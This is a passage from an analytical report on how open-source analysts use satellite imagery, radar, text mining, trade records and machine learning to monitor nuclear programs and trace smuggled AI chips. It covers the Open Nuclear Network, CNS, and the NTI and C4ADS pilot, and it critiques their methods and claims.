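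In the first of two main stages, a game engine arranges plain 3D models of reactors, cooling towers, stacks and other buildings on a grid, usually in less than a second. The user can set the camera angle, time of day and cloud cover, and can show more activity by adding steam or filling the parking lot with cars. The resulting image has the right layout but looks like a toy. In the second stage, an image-generating model redraws it in a realistic style, guided by the outlines and depths of the original, a text prompt and sometimes a real satellite photograph.

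The second stage tends to lose details that would show activity, such as steam and cars, so the researchers copy them back from the game-engine version. On close inspection, the pictures still have simplified streets, lopsided buildings and shadows that are sometimes inconsistent with one another. Duitsman used shadows to test North Korea's account of its missile launch, so an analyst trained on such pictures could learn to distrust a sound method, and a classifier could learn to ignore a useful clue.

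Hoster and colleagues identify three sources of bias. First, the modellers based their imaginary plant on what they knew of real ones. Second, they used a photograph of an existing plant as a guide to style. Third, the image generator had learned what to associate with the words "nuclear power plant" from what was probably a small number of pictures. Its training data evidently included few satellite images of any kind, because when the researchers gave the text prompt too much weight and asked for autumn or winter, it drew the background as if seen from near the ground.

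All three biases make the artificial pictures more likely to show plants that look the way people expect. Thousands of such pictures would therefore add little new information, and a detector trained on them might do worst on a plant that is disguised or has an unusual design. Only a test on real sites could show how much the pictures had helped, and the field lacks real sites to test on.

### Reading text in bulk

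Text is far more plentiful than pictures of missile plants. Ian Stewart, Alexander Lee and Ahmed ElGebaly at King's College London built a platform to collect and sort text for Project Alpha, a group that the British government had funded since 2011 to study proliferation. Stewart, an engineer by training, later began working on AI governance at CNS.

According to their paper in the 2018 special issue, the platform queried GDELT, a service that tracks media in 65 languages, for phrases such as "Iran missile" and "plutonium", which brought in about 5,000 new items a day. Software has to store and translate these items, pick out the names of people, companies and places, and route each item to the right analyst. Once the names are in a database, the software can chart who is connected to whom. For example, the team kept a database of suspected North Korean entities in China and looked for any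 two that shared a telephone number or email address, a hint that one was a front for the other.

Stewart, Lee and ElGebaly tested how well software recognizes names, which these charts depend on. They gave four services the same news article about Iranian missiles, and one, Alchemy, listed the Shehab-4 missile as a city. They then matched names in the article to entries in DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia. Leaving aside generic terms such as "missile", they judged eight of 14 matches correct, five wrong and one probably wrong. The software mistook the Saeqeh missile for a fighter jet, and a journalist for a Scottish-born politician with the same name. In a chart of suspected smugglers, a mistake like that could connect an innocent person to a weapons program.

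One article is too small a test to rank the services, and the three researchers say their judgments of the tools rest on impressions rather than sound statistical tests. They had not yet effectively deployed a classifier to sort articles by relevance. It would have needed a large set of labelled articles in every language, much as a missile-site classifier needs labelled sites. When they tried Google's image-recognition service, it correctly linked a picture of a pressure gauge to pressure measurement but identified a photographed stapler as a computer mouse.

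They also found two problems that accuracy scores don't measure. Google and Microsoft kept improving their online translators, so the same document could get a different translation a few months later, which makes it harder to show how a conclusion was reached. Using an outside service also requires sending it the text, and investigators may not want to reveal which documents matter. The paper concludes that automation should take over routine collection and sorting while people do the analysis.

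Project Alpha's main success by then had come from customs and trade data, which helped it find a suspected centrifuge plant under construction in Pakistan. The Nuclear Threat Initiative and C4ADS, a non-profit that analyses public data, later applied machine learning to trade records on a larger scale.

### Users of models and builders of models

Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* (2024) reports that the IAEA now uses machine learning on satellite images and scientific publications to check whether states have declared all their nuclear activities. It also warns that satellite images can be faked and says that large, unbiased datasets are needed. The South Korean company SI Analytics launched a program that searches images from Planet and other suppliers for signs of North Korean mobile missiles, according to Defense Daily's *Korean Satellite Analytics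 Company Launches Program Aimed At North Korean Ballistic Missiles*.

Stanford HAI noted in April 2024 that software could already detect ships, aircraft and railcars, but that no automatic method could tell whether a site was making nuclear weapons. The signs were too subtle, varied too much between facilities, and were often deliberately hidden. Newer models may do better, but they do not increase the number of known sites available for testing them.

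Some of the largest recent finds involved targets that are easy to recognise once someone looks in the right place. In 2021, open-source researchers discovered 320 new missile silos in China (Korda 2026, *Eyes in the Sky*). The silo fields were recognisable by their distinctive domes, and researchers had spent years following clues in Chinese state media. Sites with no such marker still take detailed individual study. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, did not publish what it called the first in-depth open-source study confirming North Korea's Sinpung-dong missile base until August 2025. CSIS (2025) estimates that the base houses six to nine intercontinental missiles.

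Yanliang Pan, a research associate at CNS, wrote *Next-Generation OSINT*, a 2026 article in the center's journal, The Nonproliferation Review. CNS describes it as a study of how AI is transforming the open-source monitoring of nuclear and missile threats. Pan has since also worked on AI governance. Pan's CNS biography lists degrees in Eurasian, Russian and East European studies and in nonproliferation, and earlier research on the Russian and Chinese nuclear industries.

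That background is typical of the center, where the documented skill is in using models and judging their results. In the search for missile sites, Planet supplied the machine-learning product and OmniSci the software. CNS contributed the observation about mountain roads, and its analysts had to judge the candidates. It is less clear who designed the search, because OmniSci issued two versions of its announcement. In one, "we" chose the data and the method. The other credits CNS with both choices.

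CNS and a short-term consultant built the first version of Geo4Nonpro, the center's crowdsourcing site for satellite images, in 2016, and the company Harris Geospatial built the second (Hanham, Lewis and colleagues, *Geo4Nonpro 2.0*, 2018). Airbus staff spent three days in Monterey teaching the team to read radar images. Harris taught three team members to work with hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths of light and can help identify materials on the ground. The team hoped the site's users would provide enough material to automate some of the analysis, but 237 of the 526 invited experts joined, which Hanham and colleagues considered too few for machine learning.

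By late 2024 the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies was also explaining AI models to others in its field. Its *Generative AI and WMD Nonproliferation* (2024) has sections on performance metrics, benchmarks and the differences between closed and open-source models. Someone who can write or teach this material can question a developer's accuracy figures, even if they can't train a neural network.

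Most of the documented model builders worked at US government laboratories. Gastelum and Shead retrained a network and measured its errors, with funding from the government's nuclear nonproliferation research office. At Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, Glenski, Ayton and colleagues developed models to detect and forecast the spread of weapons expertise (*Learning Global Proliferation Expertise Evolution using AI-Driven Analytics and Public Information*, 2022). The King's College team was partly a builder, since it wrote its own platform but ran it on other people's models. Members of the two communities do meet. At a CNS conference on AI in April 2026, Gastelum sat on a panel with Pan and the center's founder, William Potter.

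## Open Nuclear Network in Vienna

Melissa Hanham, who had looked for missile sites on Google Earth at CNS, later helped lead a new group in Vienna called Open Nuclear Network (ONN). It was active by July 2019 as a program of One Earth Future, a private foundation in Colorado funded by the Canadian philanthropist Marcel Arsenault and his wife, Cynda Collins Arsenault. ONN officially launched on March 10, 2020.

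According to Open Nuclear Network's *New Programme Aims to Reduce the Risk of Nuclear Weapons Use* (2020), the group (ONN) wanted to reduce the risk that a state would use nuclear weapons because of error, uncertainty or misdirection. In a crisis, governments have little time and little reason to trust one another's intelligence. ONN's analysts would offer facts from open sources, which every side could check. A network of former officials, military officers and diplomats would take the analysts' briefings to heads of state and the people around them. Lewis's team at CNS had briefed American officials, but ONN called itself non-aligned. It chose Vienna because the IAEA and many arms control diplomats work there.

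Open Nuclear Network still describes its purpose much the same way, but gives no example of a briefing that changed a leader's decision. Such cases would be hard to document because these conversations are usually private.

### Staff and software

Laura Rockwood, the director at the launch, had retired from the IAEA after 28 years there, during which she led the legal office's section on nonproliferation and policy. Hanham was her deputy. Marcy Fowler, ONN's research and analysis manager according to Nukes of Hazard's *How Open-Source Intelligence Can Unlock Nuclear Secrets* (2023), may also have come from the IAEA. An "M. Fowler" co-wrote a 2018 paper on the agency's geographic data in the journal of the Institute of Nuclear Materials Management (INMM), but the surname is common and the initial isn't enough to confirm that this was her.

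ONN gave no headcount at its launch but described a core team of analysts who together spoke eight languages, including Korean, Russian and Chinese. The launch announcement and a 2024 study together name about nine people who led or worked on its research, perhaps not all at the same time. Hanham's staff biography lists satellite images, large datasets and 3D modelling among her skills, and analyst Jaewoo Shin's mentions text analysis, but neither biography mentions machine learning.

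Hanham also directed Datayo, ONN's software platform for open-source data. It was meant to bring information together, provide raw datasets and help analysts notice emerging threats. The launch announcement does not explain how the software detects a threat. ONN's accounts of its methods in the two studies described below do not mention Datayo, so it is unclear how much the analysts relied on it.

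### When to publish an image

In July 2019, before the Vienna office opened, ONN and the Stanley Center for Peace and Security, a US policy organization, held a workshop in Boulder, Colorado, on the ethics of open-source analysis. Analysts, journalists and people from satellite companies attended. The Stanley Center's *The Gray Spectrum* recounts a case they discussed. Two days after the tsunami of March 2011, an analyst obtained a satellite image of the Fukushima nuclear plant and saw that the damage was far worse than the official evacuation zone implied. She thought she might be the only person with the image, and she had four hours to decide what to do. Publishing it could warn residents but also spread panic and hinder rescuers. She sent it privately to contacts in several governments and non-governmental organizations.

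Hanham describes a similar choice of her own in *Ethics in the Age of OSINT Innocence*, an article she wrote with Shin. By her account, North Korea released photographs in 2017 of a silver sphere that it presented as a nuclear warhead. She estimated its size from Kim Jong Un's height and a missile in the background, and studied the wires and panels on its surface. She decided not to publish the measurements because they might help someone else design a weapon or make North Korean propaganda more believable. A year earlier Nate Taylor, also at CNS, had evidently reached a different decision about similar information and published the approximate diameter of a sphere that Kim had posed with.

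Most participants said they had taught themselves whatever ethics they knew. When the organizers asked them to rate the resources available for such decisions, the overwhelming answer was that they knew of none. The workshop introduced them to a framework from the Markkula Center, an ethics institute, in which an analyst works through ten questions. The questions begin with who could be harmed and which facts are missing, and end with a review of how the decision turned out. In between, the analyst compares the options by five standards:

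- the balance of good and harm
- people's rights
- equal treatment
- the good of the community
- the kind of person the analyst wants to be

The framework is mainly useful for making analysts state their assumptions, so that others can challenge them. It doesn't produce an answer by itself. In the Fukushima case, respect for residents' rights favors telling them about the danger, but the balance of good and harm could favor either choice, depending on how likely panic was.

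Participants also wanted a code of conduct, peer review and perhaps an ombudsman to investigate complaints. Some worried that a code would be little more than branding, and the Stanley Center cites research that found little evidence of codes improving behavior. Peer review takes time, but analysts and their employers gain attention by publishing quickly. Another weakness Hanham and Shin noticed was that North Americans and Europeans dominated the field, with few analysts from Asia, Africa or South America.

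Open Nuclear Network (ONN) adopted its *Code Of Ethics* in June 2020. Under the code, staff may collect only open-source information, must review one another's work before publication, and should not put speed ahead of accuracy. They should avoid publishing anything that escalates a conflict, and the director has the final say in a dilemma. For quantitative work, analysts should explain how their data might be biased, admit gaps in their own technical understanding, and publish the materials others would need to repeat the study.

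It is less clear how strictly ONN enforced these rules. The workshop report said that employment would depend on following a code, but the published code describes itself as a guide and "not a set of rules". It does require annual training and makes ethics part of performance evaluations.

The wider field moved more slowly. The Stanley Center's *Feeling the Burden* (2022), which followed interviews with analysts and journalists, deliberately stopped short of prescribing a framework. Hanham's workbook for the Stanley Center, *Setting Your Moral Compass* (2022), applied the Markkula questions to six cases based on real dilemmas. In November 2022, *Navigating Ethical Dilemmas in Open Source Information Analysis*, by Laderman, Xu and colleagues, was still proposing a code for non-governmental groups and verification organizations to share. The training did spread, and in July 2025 Stanley Center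 staff taught the ethics session at a week-long course for more than two dozen young nuclear analysts, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Training the next generation of nuclear analysts* (2025).

### Radar over a mine, a mountain and a reactor

For an IAEA symposium in 2022, Shin, Fowler and Pasquali (2022), in *Usage of Synthetic Aperture Radar Data for Nuclear Fuel Cycle Monitoring*, tried several radar methods on three kinds of nuclear site. They used images from the Sentinel-1 satellites. An ordinary radar picture shows how strong each echo is, but these methods depend mainly on phase, the point in its cycle at which the returning wave arrives. If the ground moves between two passes of the satellite, the wave travels a slightly different distance and the phase changes:

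- movement toward or away from the satellite = wavelength × phase change in radians ÷ 4π

Sentinel-1's radar waves are about 5.5 centimeters long, so a movement of 2.8 millimeters shifts the phase by a tenth of a cycle. Moist air can also shift the phase, which is one reason analysts combine many images instead of relying on one pair.

At the West Mynkuduk mine in Kazakhstan, operators dissolve uranium underground and pump the solution to the surface, so no pits or ore piles are visible from above. This method now produces more than half of the world's uranium. In an optical image, Shin and colleagues could see some processing buildings and vehicle tracks, but not where the uranium was being extracted.

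They first measured coherence, which is how well the pattern of phases in one image matches the pattern in another. Undisturbed ground keeps its pattern, while vehicles and drilling disrupt it. Using 43 images from July 2021 to July 2022, they colored the map blue where average coherence was high and red where it varied a lot relative to its average:

- coefficient of variation = standard deviation ÷ mean

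The paper prints this fraction upside down, apparently by mistake, since that version would show the most stable ground in the deepest red. The map clearly showed disturbed ground across the site, but coherence alone cannot show whether drilling or driving disturbed it.

To find the extraction area, they used the small baseline subset method (SBAS), which combines many pairs of images to estimate how fast the ground is rising or sinking. SBAS works best on open, natural land. It showed movement in a smaller area where they presumed mining was under way. In *Leveraging SAR for Nuclear Fuel Cycle Monitoring*, a set of slides on the same research, Shin adds that the movement sped up from early 2022 at two possible extraction points. These locations are tentative because the paper doesn't compare the map with the mine's own records. It also gives no way to convert ground movement into tonnes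 of uranium.

Shin and colleagues' case study for enrichment plants was a mountain near Natanz, Iran, where other analysts had spotted new tunnels in late 2020. They applied SBAS to 201 images from southbound satellite passes and 192 from northbound passes, which give different views of the slopes. The images covered 2014 to 2022. The strongest movement just above the tunnel entrances accelerated between late 2020 and early 2021, when the digging began.

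This is a better test than the mine because other sources gave the date of the excavation. But radar could not show what Iran intended to put inside, because both uses analysts had suggested, an enrichment plant or a centrifuge factory, would need tunnels. The result also doesn't show that radar would have found the site if nobody had known where to look, and the paper doesn't estimate how many false alarms a search of all Iran would produce.

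The paper examines the safety of two reactors at Yongbyon in North Korea, on a site that is often at risk of flooding. It uses both SBAS and permanent scatterers, a method that tracks individual points that reflect radar strongly and steadily over years, which are common on buildings. Neither method detected substantial movement between 2015 and 2022. This offers some reassurance about the structures, but it isn't evidence of what the reactors were producing or whether they were running. The paper includes no reactor with known subsidence for comparison, so it doesn't show how much damage the methods would miss.

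The paper identifies the satellite, the dates and the methods, so a specialist could attempt the same analysis. It mentions no code or processing files, although ONN's code of ethics calls for replication materials.

### Four nuclear test sites

In a 2024 study, ONN examined the harder question of whether commercial images can show that states are keeping their promises not to test nuclear weapons. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions but has never entered into force. The United States has signed but not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023. Compliance is hardest to verify for very small experiments. The United States interprets the treaty as allowing subcritical experiments, in which nuclear material does not reach a self-sustaining chain reaction. A supercritical test, in which the chain reaction grows, is forbidden even if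 it releases very little energy.

For *Strengthening Nuclear Test Ban Monitoring and Verification*, Shin, Richard and colleagues (2024) studied sites in North Korea, the United States, Russia and China from July 2023 to March 2024. ONN worked with VERTIC, a verification research center in London, with support from Britain's Foreign Office. The researchers first used documents and earlier research to draw up lists of signs to look for. They then ordered optical images with a resolution of 0.3 or 0.5 meters for areas smaller than 5 square kilometers, and used coarser images to watch the surrounding land. High-resolution radar covered Russia's Arctic site during the polar night, from about November to February.

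The North Korean site, Punggye-ri, has four tunnels. North Korea carried out six tests there between 2006 and 2017, then blew up the tunnel entrances in front of foreign journalists in 2018. Workers dug out Tunnel 3 between March and May 2022, and ONN published four updates on their progress from March 28 to April 21. By the time of the 2024 study, the tunnel seemed ready for one or two tests, but the images showed only minor traffic. Shin and colleagues concluded that the site was probably on standby.

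Analysts could be fairly confident that no test was imminent at Tunnel 4, because its entrance was still collapsed and reopening it would probably take at least three to four months of visible work. A lack of visible activity was weaker evidence at Tunnel 3, where North Korea might need to do little that a satellite would see. Preparations for the February 2013 test had been visible two to three months ahead, but analysts saw no such clear signs before the January 2016 test.

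In Nevada, the study's method could be checked against a known event. On October 18, 2023, US government scientists set off a chemical explosion in a horizontal tunnel to improve the detection of small foreign nuclear tests, and announced it that day. ONN compared images of the tunnel entrance taken three days and about a month after the explosion, both on weekends. It also compared images of a nearby camp taken two days and about two weeks after the explosion, both on weekday afternoons. Matching the days helped rule out differences between working days and weekends.

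Vehicles and equipment disappeared from both places over time, probably because measurements after the explosion had ended. But vehicles moved around the whole site throughout, and ordinary maintenance could have looked the same. Even though Shin and colleagues knew the date and place, they could not confidently identify the activity as a test. They would have needed a long record of normal traffic, or a lucky picture of a device going into the tunnel. They also judged it nearly impossible to distinguish a chemical explosion like this one from a subcritical or very small supercritical experiment using satellite images alone.

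This is the study's most useful result, although it comes from a single explosion and the published comparisons have no image from before it. Satellite imagery is even more limited at PULSE, the underground complex in Nevada where the United States conducts subcritical experiments. The United States carried out 33 known experiments of this kind between 1997 and August 2023. Almost all of the work at PULSE is out of sight, so to capture any sign of it, a satellite would have to pass over just as heavy equipment reached the elevator shaft.

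At Novaya Zemlya, Russia's nuclear test site, at least six tunnels looked usable from outside. This was consistent with Russian statements about staying ready to test, but it did not show whether some Russian activities since 1996 had broken the ban on supercritical tests, as the United States had alleged. At Lop Nur in China, Shin and colleagues saw a new horizontal tunnel, drilling of vertical shafts and possible digging for another underground facility, but they could not determine what the construction was for.

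Shin and colleagues found no sign that a full-scale test was imminent at any of the sites, but could not rule out very small tests at any of them. They also said they were not trying to determine whether states were complying. In the terms Ulrich and colleagues use, ONN was monitoring the sites and leaving verification to governments. Shin and colleagues recommend using images alongside the treaty organization's monitoring system, and urge states to publish more about what they do at the sites.

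Shin and colleagues don't discuss AI, but an image of a running data center would leave a similar doubt about what its owner was using it for.

### ONN and its funder since 2024

In June 2024 ONN moved from One Earth Future to PAX sapiens, another foundation that the Arsenaults established and fund. Open Nuclear Network (2024) says the move was meant to separate One Earth Future's peacebuilding from PAX's focus on catastrophic risks. PAX concentrates on pandemics, war between the United States and China, and the use of nuclear weapons, and does not list AI as a priority. It has also joined a two-year, $10.2 million donor consortium on nuclear risk, led by the Carnegie Corporation of New York, in which each donor controls its own grants (*PAX sapiens joins new philanthropic consortium to reduce nuclear risks*).

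ONN started with the Korean Peninsula and now covers the Euro-Atlantic and Trans-Pacific regions. It still does technical research. Its *Modeling Plutonium Production in the Experimental Light Water Reactor of North Korea* describes a journal article Shin co-wrote, which combines satellite images with a computer model of a reactor core to study how much plutonium North Korea's newer reactor could produce.

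But forecasting has become central. In Open Nuclear Network's *Project Loop*, experts collect signs of nuclear risk each month and estimate the probability of events such as a nuclear test within six months. ONN then combines their estimates and takes the results to policymakers. It claims that a combined forecast is "always more accurate than any single person's view", which is wrong. Suppose three experts put the chance of a test at 10%, 40% and 70%, and no test takes place. A common measure of error is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 0 or 1:

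- average error of the three experts = (0.01 + 0.16 + 0.49) ÷ 3 = 0.22
- error of their average forecast, 40% = 0.16
- error of the expert who said 10% = 0.01

The group does better than its members do on average, but worse than its best member. Combining forecasts still makes sense because nobody knows in advance who the best member will be. Under ONN's code, staff should avoid deterministic claims that their analysis can't support.

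Machine learning has played little visible part in ONN's monitoring. In the radar paper, Shin and colleagues expected it to help automate image processing, but they did not use it. Project Loop relies on human judgment.

ONN has done more work on how AI might affect nuclear weapons. At an effective altruism conference in Prague in May 2025, two staff members led about 50 people through forecasting exercises on AI and nuclear policy (*ONN leads forecasting workshop on AI and nuclear nexus at EAGxPrague*). Some participants worked in AI, but ONN reports no joint project or paper from the event.

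ONN also published *AI and Nuclear Strategy Under Trump 2.0* (2025), a guest post by Alice Saltini, a non-resident expert on AI at CNS. She argues that AI could influence nuclear decisions even if no government lets it control a launch. Armed forces are already adding AI to conventional systems that are entangled with nuclear ones, so an error in one could affect the other. She recommends estimating the probability of such failures before relying on the technology. The post covers US regulation and chip export controls as background, which brings it closer to AI governance than ONN's other work, but its main subject is nuclear decision-making. It carries a disclaimer that the views are not necessarily ONN's.

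Web searches pairing Open Nuclear Network (ONN) and PAX sapiens with AI governance, AI grants and AI in nuclear command found no paper by either organization on governing AI itself. The searches did not cover news archives, preprint servers, PAX's website or every one of the 383 items in ONN's *Articles and Reports*, so they could have missed one.

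## The trade-data pilot by the Nuclear Threat Initiative and C4ADS

Trade records show who is buying equipment for the buildings that appear in satellite images. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), the Washington group that had commissioned missile models from CNS, spent two years working with the Center for Advanced Defense Studies (C4ADS) to test whether such records could reveal unknown companies that buy for nuclear weapons programs. Arterburn, Dumbacher and Stoutland (2021) published the results in January 2021 as *Signals in the Noise*, which is also the title of the 2026 paper on AI systems escaping human control.

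NTI contributed nuclear expertise and relied on C4ADS for data management, engineering and analysis instead of building its own technical team. C4ADS also relied on others for data and software. It held more than 800 million shipment records from ten providers, and for an earlier study it had prepared its data in Foundry, a platform made by the software company Palantir. Jason Arterburn, who led the work on weapons proliferation at C4ADS, had studied economics and China. Erin Dumbacher of NTI had a background in international affairs, and her colleague Page Stoutland was a chemist who had worked at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The three thank five other people at C4ADS but don't identify who built the models.

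### From known buyers to unknown ones

The project used data from bills of lading, the documents that accompany individual shipments. Each record can list the sender, the receiver and the goods. Nonproliferation analysts had mostly used national trade statistics, which don't identify companies.

The team looked at who was trading with whom. They had tried the simplest approach, searching the records for controlled products, but it was of little use for discovering new buyers because customs categories are too broad to pick out nuclear equipment. Arterburn pointed out in Physics Today's *New tools are proposed to prevent nuclear proliferation* (2021) that no bill of lading specifically identifies a nuclear weapon component.

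C4ADS had first done this in 2019, largely by hand, for Pakistan. Margolin and Bukharin (2020), in *Trick of the Trade*, explain the steps. Analysts started with companies that the US and Japanese governments had listed for buying on behalf of Pakistan's nuclear program. They looked for these companies in more than four million Pakistani trade records, using fuzzy searches, which accept near matches as well as exact spellings. They then worked outward to the suppliers and back to Pakistan:

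- 55 known buyers formed the starting point.
- 955 foreign companies had sent them goods.
- 33 of those suppliers had sent goods to at least two of the known buyers.
- 46 other Pakistani companies bought from the 33 and looked high-risk after further checks.

Requiring two known buyers removes many ordinary exporters with only one bad customer. People still had to judge the companies' products, addresses and owners to reach the final 46. In their general description of the method, Arterburn and colleagues suggest ranking candidates by how many of the central suppliers they use, or by the share or volume of their trade with those suppliers. An analyst would then check the top candidates against company registries, property records, social media or satellite images.

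One of the 33 suppliers was Sunton Tech, a Hong Kong electronics seller that no government had listed as a proliferation concern. Trade records showed it supplying at least seven listed Pakistani companies and two of the 46. One of those two gave the same address as an organization that, according to a 1993 German court verdict, had bought equipment for Pakistan's Khan Research Laboratories. This is a good reason to investigate but doesn't prove a crime. Margolin and Bukharin say that analysts can seldom tell whether a shipment was illegal without export licence records, which are not public.

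The 2021 report makes the Pakistan result look larger than it was. A graphic lists 3,080 "new entities of concern in Pakistan", but in the original study, 3,080 was the size of the whole network, including foreign suppliers, before analysts narrowed it down.

No public list existed of companies buying for the Indian nuclear program, so C4ADS analysts instead collected more than 40,000 public tenders, the documents in which state bodies invite bids and award contracts. From these they identified 222 companies that had worked for seven nuclear facilities outside IAEA safeguards, 86 of them for more than one facility. C4ADS later used Chinese procurement documents to look for AI chips.

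### Finding known companies under other names

The Pakistan study took too much labor to repeat every week. Much of the work was cleaning company names. In the report's invented example, a firm called "Big Technology Electronics Co., Ltd." might also appear as "Big Technology Electronics Company" or "Big Tech Electric". A simple rule can fix the first variation, but "Big Tech Electric" could be a different firm.

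The team trained a random forest to find such records. A random forest is a large set of decision trees, each built from a different random sample of the data, which vote on the answer. The inputs included the company's address, its trading partners and the contents of the shipment, so the model could identify a listed company even when the name was garbled.

The training method, positive-unlabelled learning, suited the available data. Analysts knew that some shipments belonged to listed companies, but they couldn't assume that the rest belonged to innocent ones, because some were listed companies' shipments recorded under misspelled names. An ordinary classifier would have learned to reject those shipments, whereas positive-unlabelled learning treats all the unlabelled shipments as unknown.

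The model found up to twice as many shipments by known companies as a conventional screen. It captured about 12,000 additional shipments and saved 200 analyst hours, although Arterburn and colleagues don't explain how they measured the time saved or over what period. In their executive summary, they say the model found twice as many "potentially high-risk entities" as earlier manual work, and NTI's web page for the project, *Detecting Proliferation Risks through Public Data*, repeats this. The body of the report doesn't support that claim, because the doubling was in shipments by companies already on a list, and the model did not perform well at finding new ones.

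The model's results on a weekly delivery of new data give a better idea of its accuracy. It flagged 46 of 6,179 shipments. Analysts reviewed the 46 in about an hour and judged two to be false alarms, so about 96% of the flags were right. Manual screening had missed several of the flagged shipments. False alarms were much less of a problem than in a search for secret missile sites, because the model had been trained on the companies it was used to find. The report doesn't include the number of those companies' shipments that the model missed.

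Several of the flagged shipments had arrived on one vessel, so analysts examined everything else it had carried and found goods for other high-risk companies. They circulated their findings within two days of the ship's arrival. Arterburn told Physics Today that an investigation could otherwise take anywhere from hours to years.

### Looking for unusual shipments

To find companies that were not on any list, the team used an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each record into a smaller set of numbers and then tries to rebuild the original. It learns to rebuild common patterns well, so a badly rebuilt record is probably unusual. Banks use the same technique to find credit card fraud. A common way to score each record is:

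- reconstruction error = average of (original value − rebuilt value)²

The engineers trained the network on all shipments except those of companies with reported links to the country's weapons programs, then ran it on the full set of records. Analysts looked at unknown shipments on which the network's errors were similar to its errors on the known high-risk ones.

This produced 50 new leads from 4.3 million rows of data. One was a company about 30 minutes from a research laboratory and enrichment plant. It had received lathes, valves, heat exchangers and measuring devices, some types of which are subject to nuclear export controls. Yet analysts could find no trace of its business online or in company registries. The network method had missed it because it had no recorded trade with companies already linked to weapons programs. The US government later acted against two of the company's foreign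 suppliers.

The "normal" training data still included undiscovered buyers' shipments, so the network was learning to rebuild some of the records it was supposed to flag as unusual. Networks also tend to do worse on any data left out of training, so the errors for known buyers may be high partly because their shipments were excluded. Engineers could check this by also holding back some ordinary shipments and comparing the errors. Arterburn and colleagues describe no such test, and their only chart of the errors is labelled illustrative.

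### How much the US listings confirm

During the project, the US Commerce Department added to its Entity List ten companies that the two methods had identified. The list restricts exports to named companies and organizations. Six of the ten came from the network analysis of Pakistan and four from the autoencoder. The report gives the total as "at least ten", but NTI's web page gives it as "as many as ten".

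The listings are the best evidence that the methods work, since US officials also considered some of the same companies suspicious. But the department can list a company for acting against US security or foreign policy interests without proving an offence in court. It is also unclear whether officials reached their view independently or used the project's leads. Physics Today writes that expert review of the autoencoder's results "led to" four listings, while the report says only that the listings happened while the research was under way.

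Outsiders can't easily check that C4ADS identified the companies first. Margolin and Bukharin's post describing three companies they had been monitoring for months is dated March 16, 2020, the same day the US government published new additions to the list. A set of predictions with an earlier date, even one kept sealed until later, would have been stronger evidence.

The success rate is also uncertain. If each of the autoencoder's 50 leads was a different company, four listings would be a success rate of 8%. The report doesn't say what analysts concluded about the rest, which might include innocent firms as well as buyers that the government had not yet noticed. It also doesn't say how many of the companies the government listed during the same period had been found by neither method, so nobody can estimate how much the methods miss.

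Margolin and Bukharin acknowledge that their approach can't detect goods smuggled past customs, and that secret weapons programs would be much harder to find than new buyers for a known program. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, who was not involved in the project, told Physics Today that buyers who knew about the technique could change their behavior to avoid it. He did not think the study had shown that the benefits outweighed the costs or that the technology was ready for wide use.

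Arterburn and colleagues suggest that proliferators may eventually be unable to evade detection. Their warning that governments could restrict or alter trade data is more convincing. They planned to study countermeasures and to test the autoencoder on regularly updated data, but NTI's project page lists no publication after the 2021 report.

### C4ADS and AI chips

AI chips present a similar problem because they have civilian and military uses and can reach a forbidden buyer through resellers in several countries. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most powerful chips to China and has usually refused to grant one, although the rules have changed several times.

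Arterburn, Dumbacher and Stoutland, who wrote the pilot study, did not apply trade records to this problem themselves, and none of them is named in C4ADS's chip publications. Arterburn told a US congressional commission in March 2021 that public data should play a larger part in responding to security risks from Chinese companies (*The Party-State in China's Military-Industrial Complex*, 2021). The testimony discussed export controls and Chinese investment in semiconductors, but came 19 months before the AI chip controls. Arterburn later joined Palantir, and Dumbacher now studies emerging technologies and nuclear weapons at the Council on Foreign Relations.

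In August 2024, C4ADS helped The New York Times investigate sales of banned Nvidia chips. According to C4ADS, its staff reviewed more than 100,000 public procurement documents and identified 12 Chinese buyers with links to the state. Some were already on the Entity List for supporting China's military. Trade records also pointed to a Vietnamese company that appeared to import servers containing restricted chips from Taiwan and had sent similar equipment to a recipient in Beijing.

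Mollie Zapata, who directed the human security program at C4ADS, said the investigation showed that its methods for detecting high-risk trade "can be applied to track the flows of computing hardware". This is direct evidence that C4ADS applied its existing expertise to AI. But Zapata did not mention the pilot, and it was the counterproliferation team, not hers, that worked with NTI.

C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (July 2026) examined contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. It counted at least 56 restricted chips, worth about $1.7 million, bought by Chinese universities and research institutes. Sellers often included the chips in large orders for many products, which made the chips harder to notice. A state-owned telecommunications institute awarded a contract for four Nvidia A100 chips to a supplier that was not an authorized Nvidia distributor. Another example,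 a tender from Shanghai Maritime University, had not yet led to a contract, so it shows only an intention to buy.

On export controls, the fact sheet also recommends that checks on intermediaries be stricter, that chip makers verify who receives their products, and that the US government work with Southeast Asian countries against diversion.

C4ADS (2026) published a fuller report in September. It used Southeast Asian trade data to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also examined who owns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, and concluded more tentatively that the company's ultimate owners "may have ties" to China.

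The India and Pakistan studies also relied mainly on procurement documents and shipment records, so C4ADS clearly used the same general approach in its chip work. There is no sign that it used machine learning there too. Its chip publications describe searches of documents, trade data and company records, and its summary of the September report mentions neither a trained model nor a search outward from a list of known buyers.

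One likely reason is that AI chips are easier to search for. A record may say "A100", but a valve for an enrichment plant has no such label. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents explicitly named, and it says the true total is almost certainly higher.

A search by product name will miss smugglers who lie about the product. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, one group exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, and falsified the descriptions of the goods and the names of the recipients. The pilot's network method could still help if a supplier sent mislabelled goods to a company with a suspicious trading history. It would be much less useful if the recipient's name was also false, or if the recipient was a new shell company with no trading history.

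### Other attempts to trace or count smuggled chips

Other investigators have used trade records. The open-source research group All Eyes on Wagner (2025) identified six shipments of A100 and H100 chips worth $642,060 bound for two Chinese companies. One route went through a Vietnamese company to Hong Kong. The group analyzed export data but followed individual companies, as C4ADS did in its chip work. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* investigated Megaspeed, whose Malaysian subsidiary bought nearly $2 billion of Nvidia products, before C4ADS published its analysis of the company's ownership.

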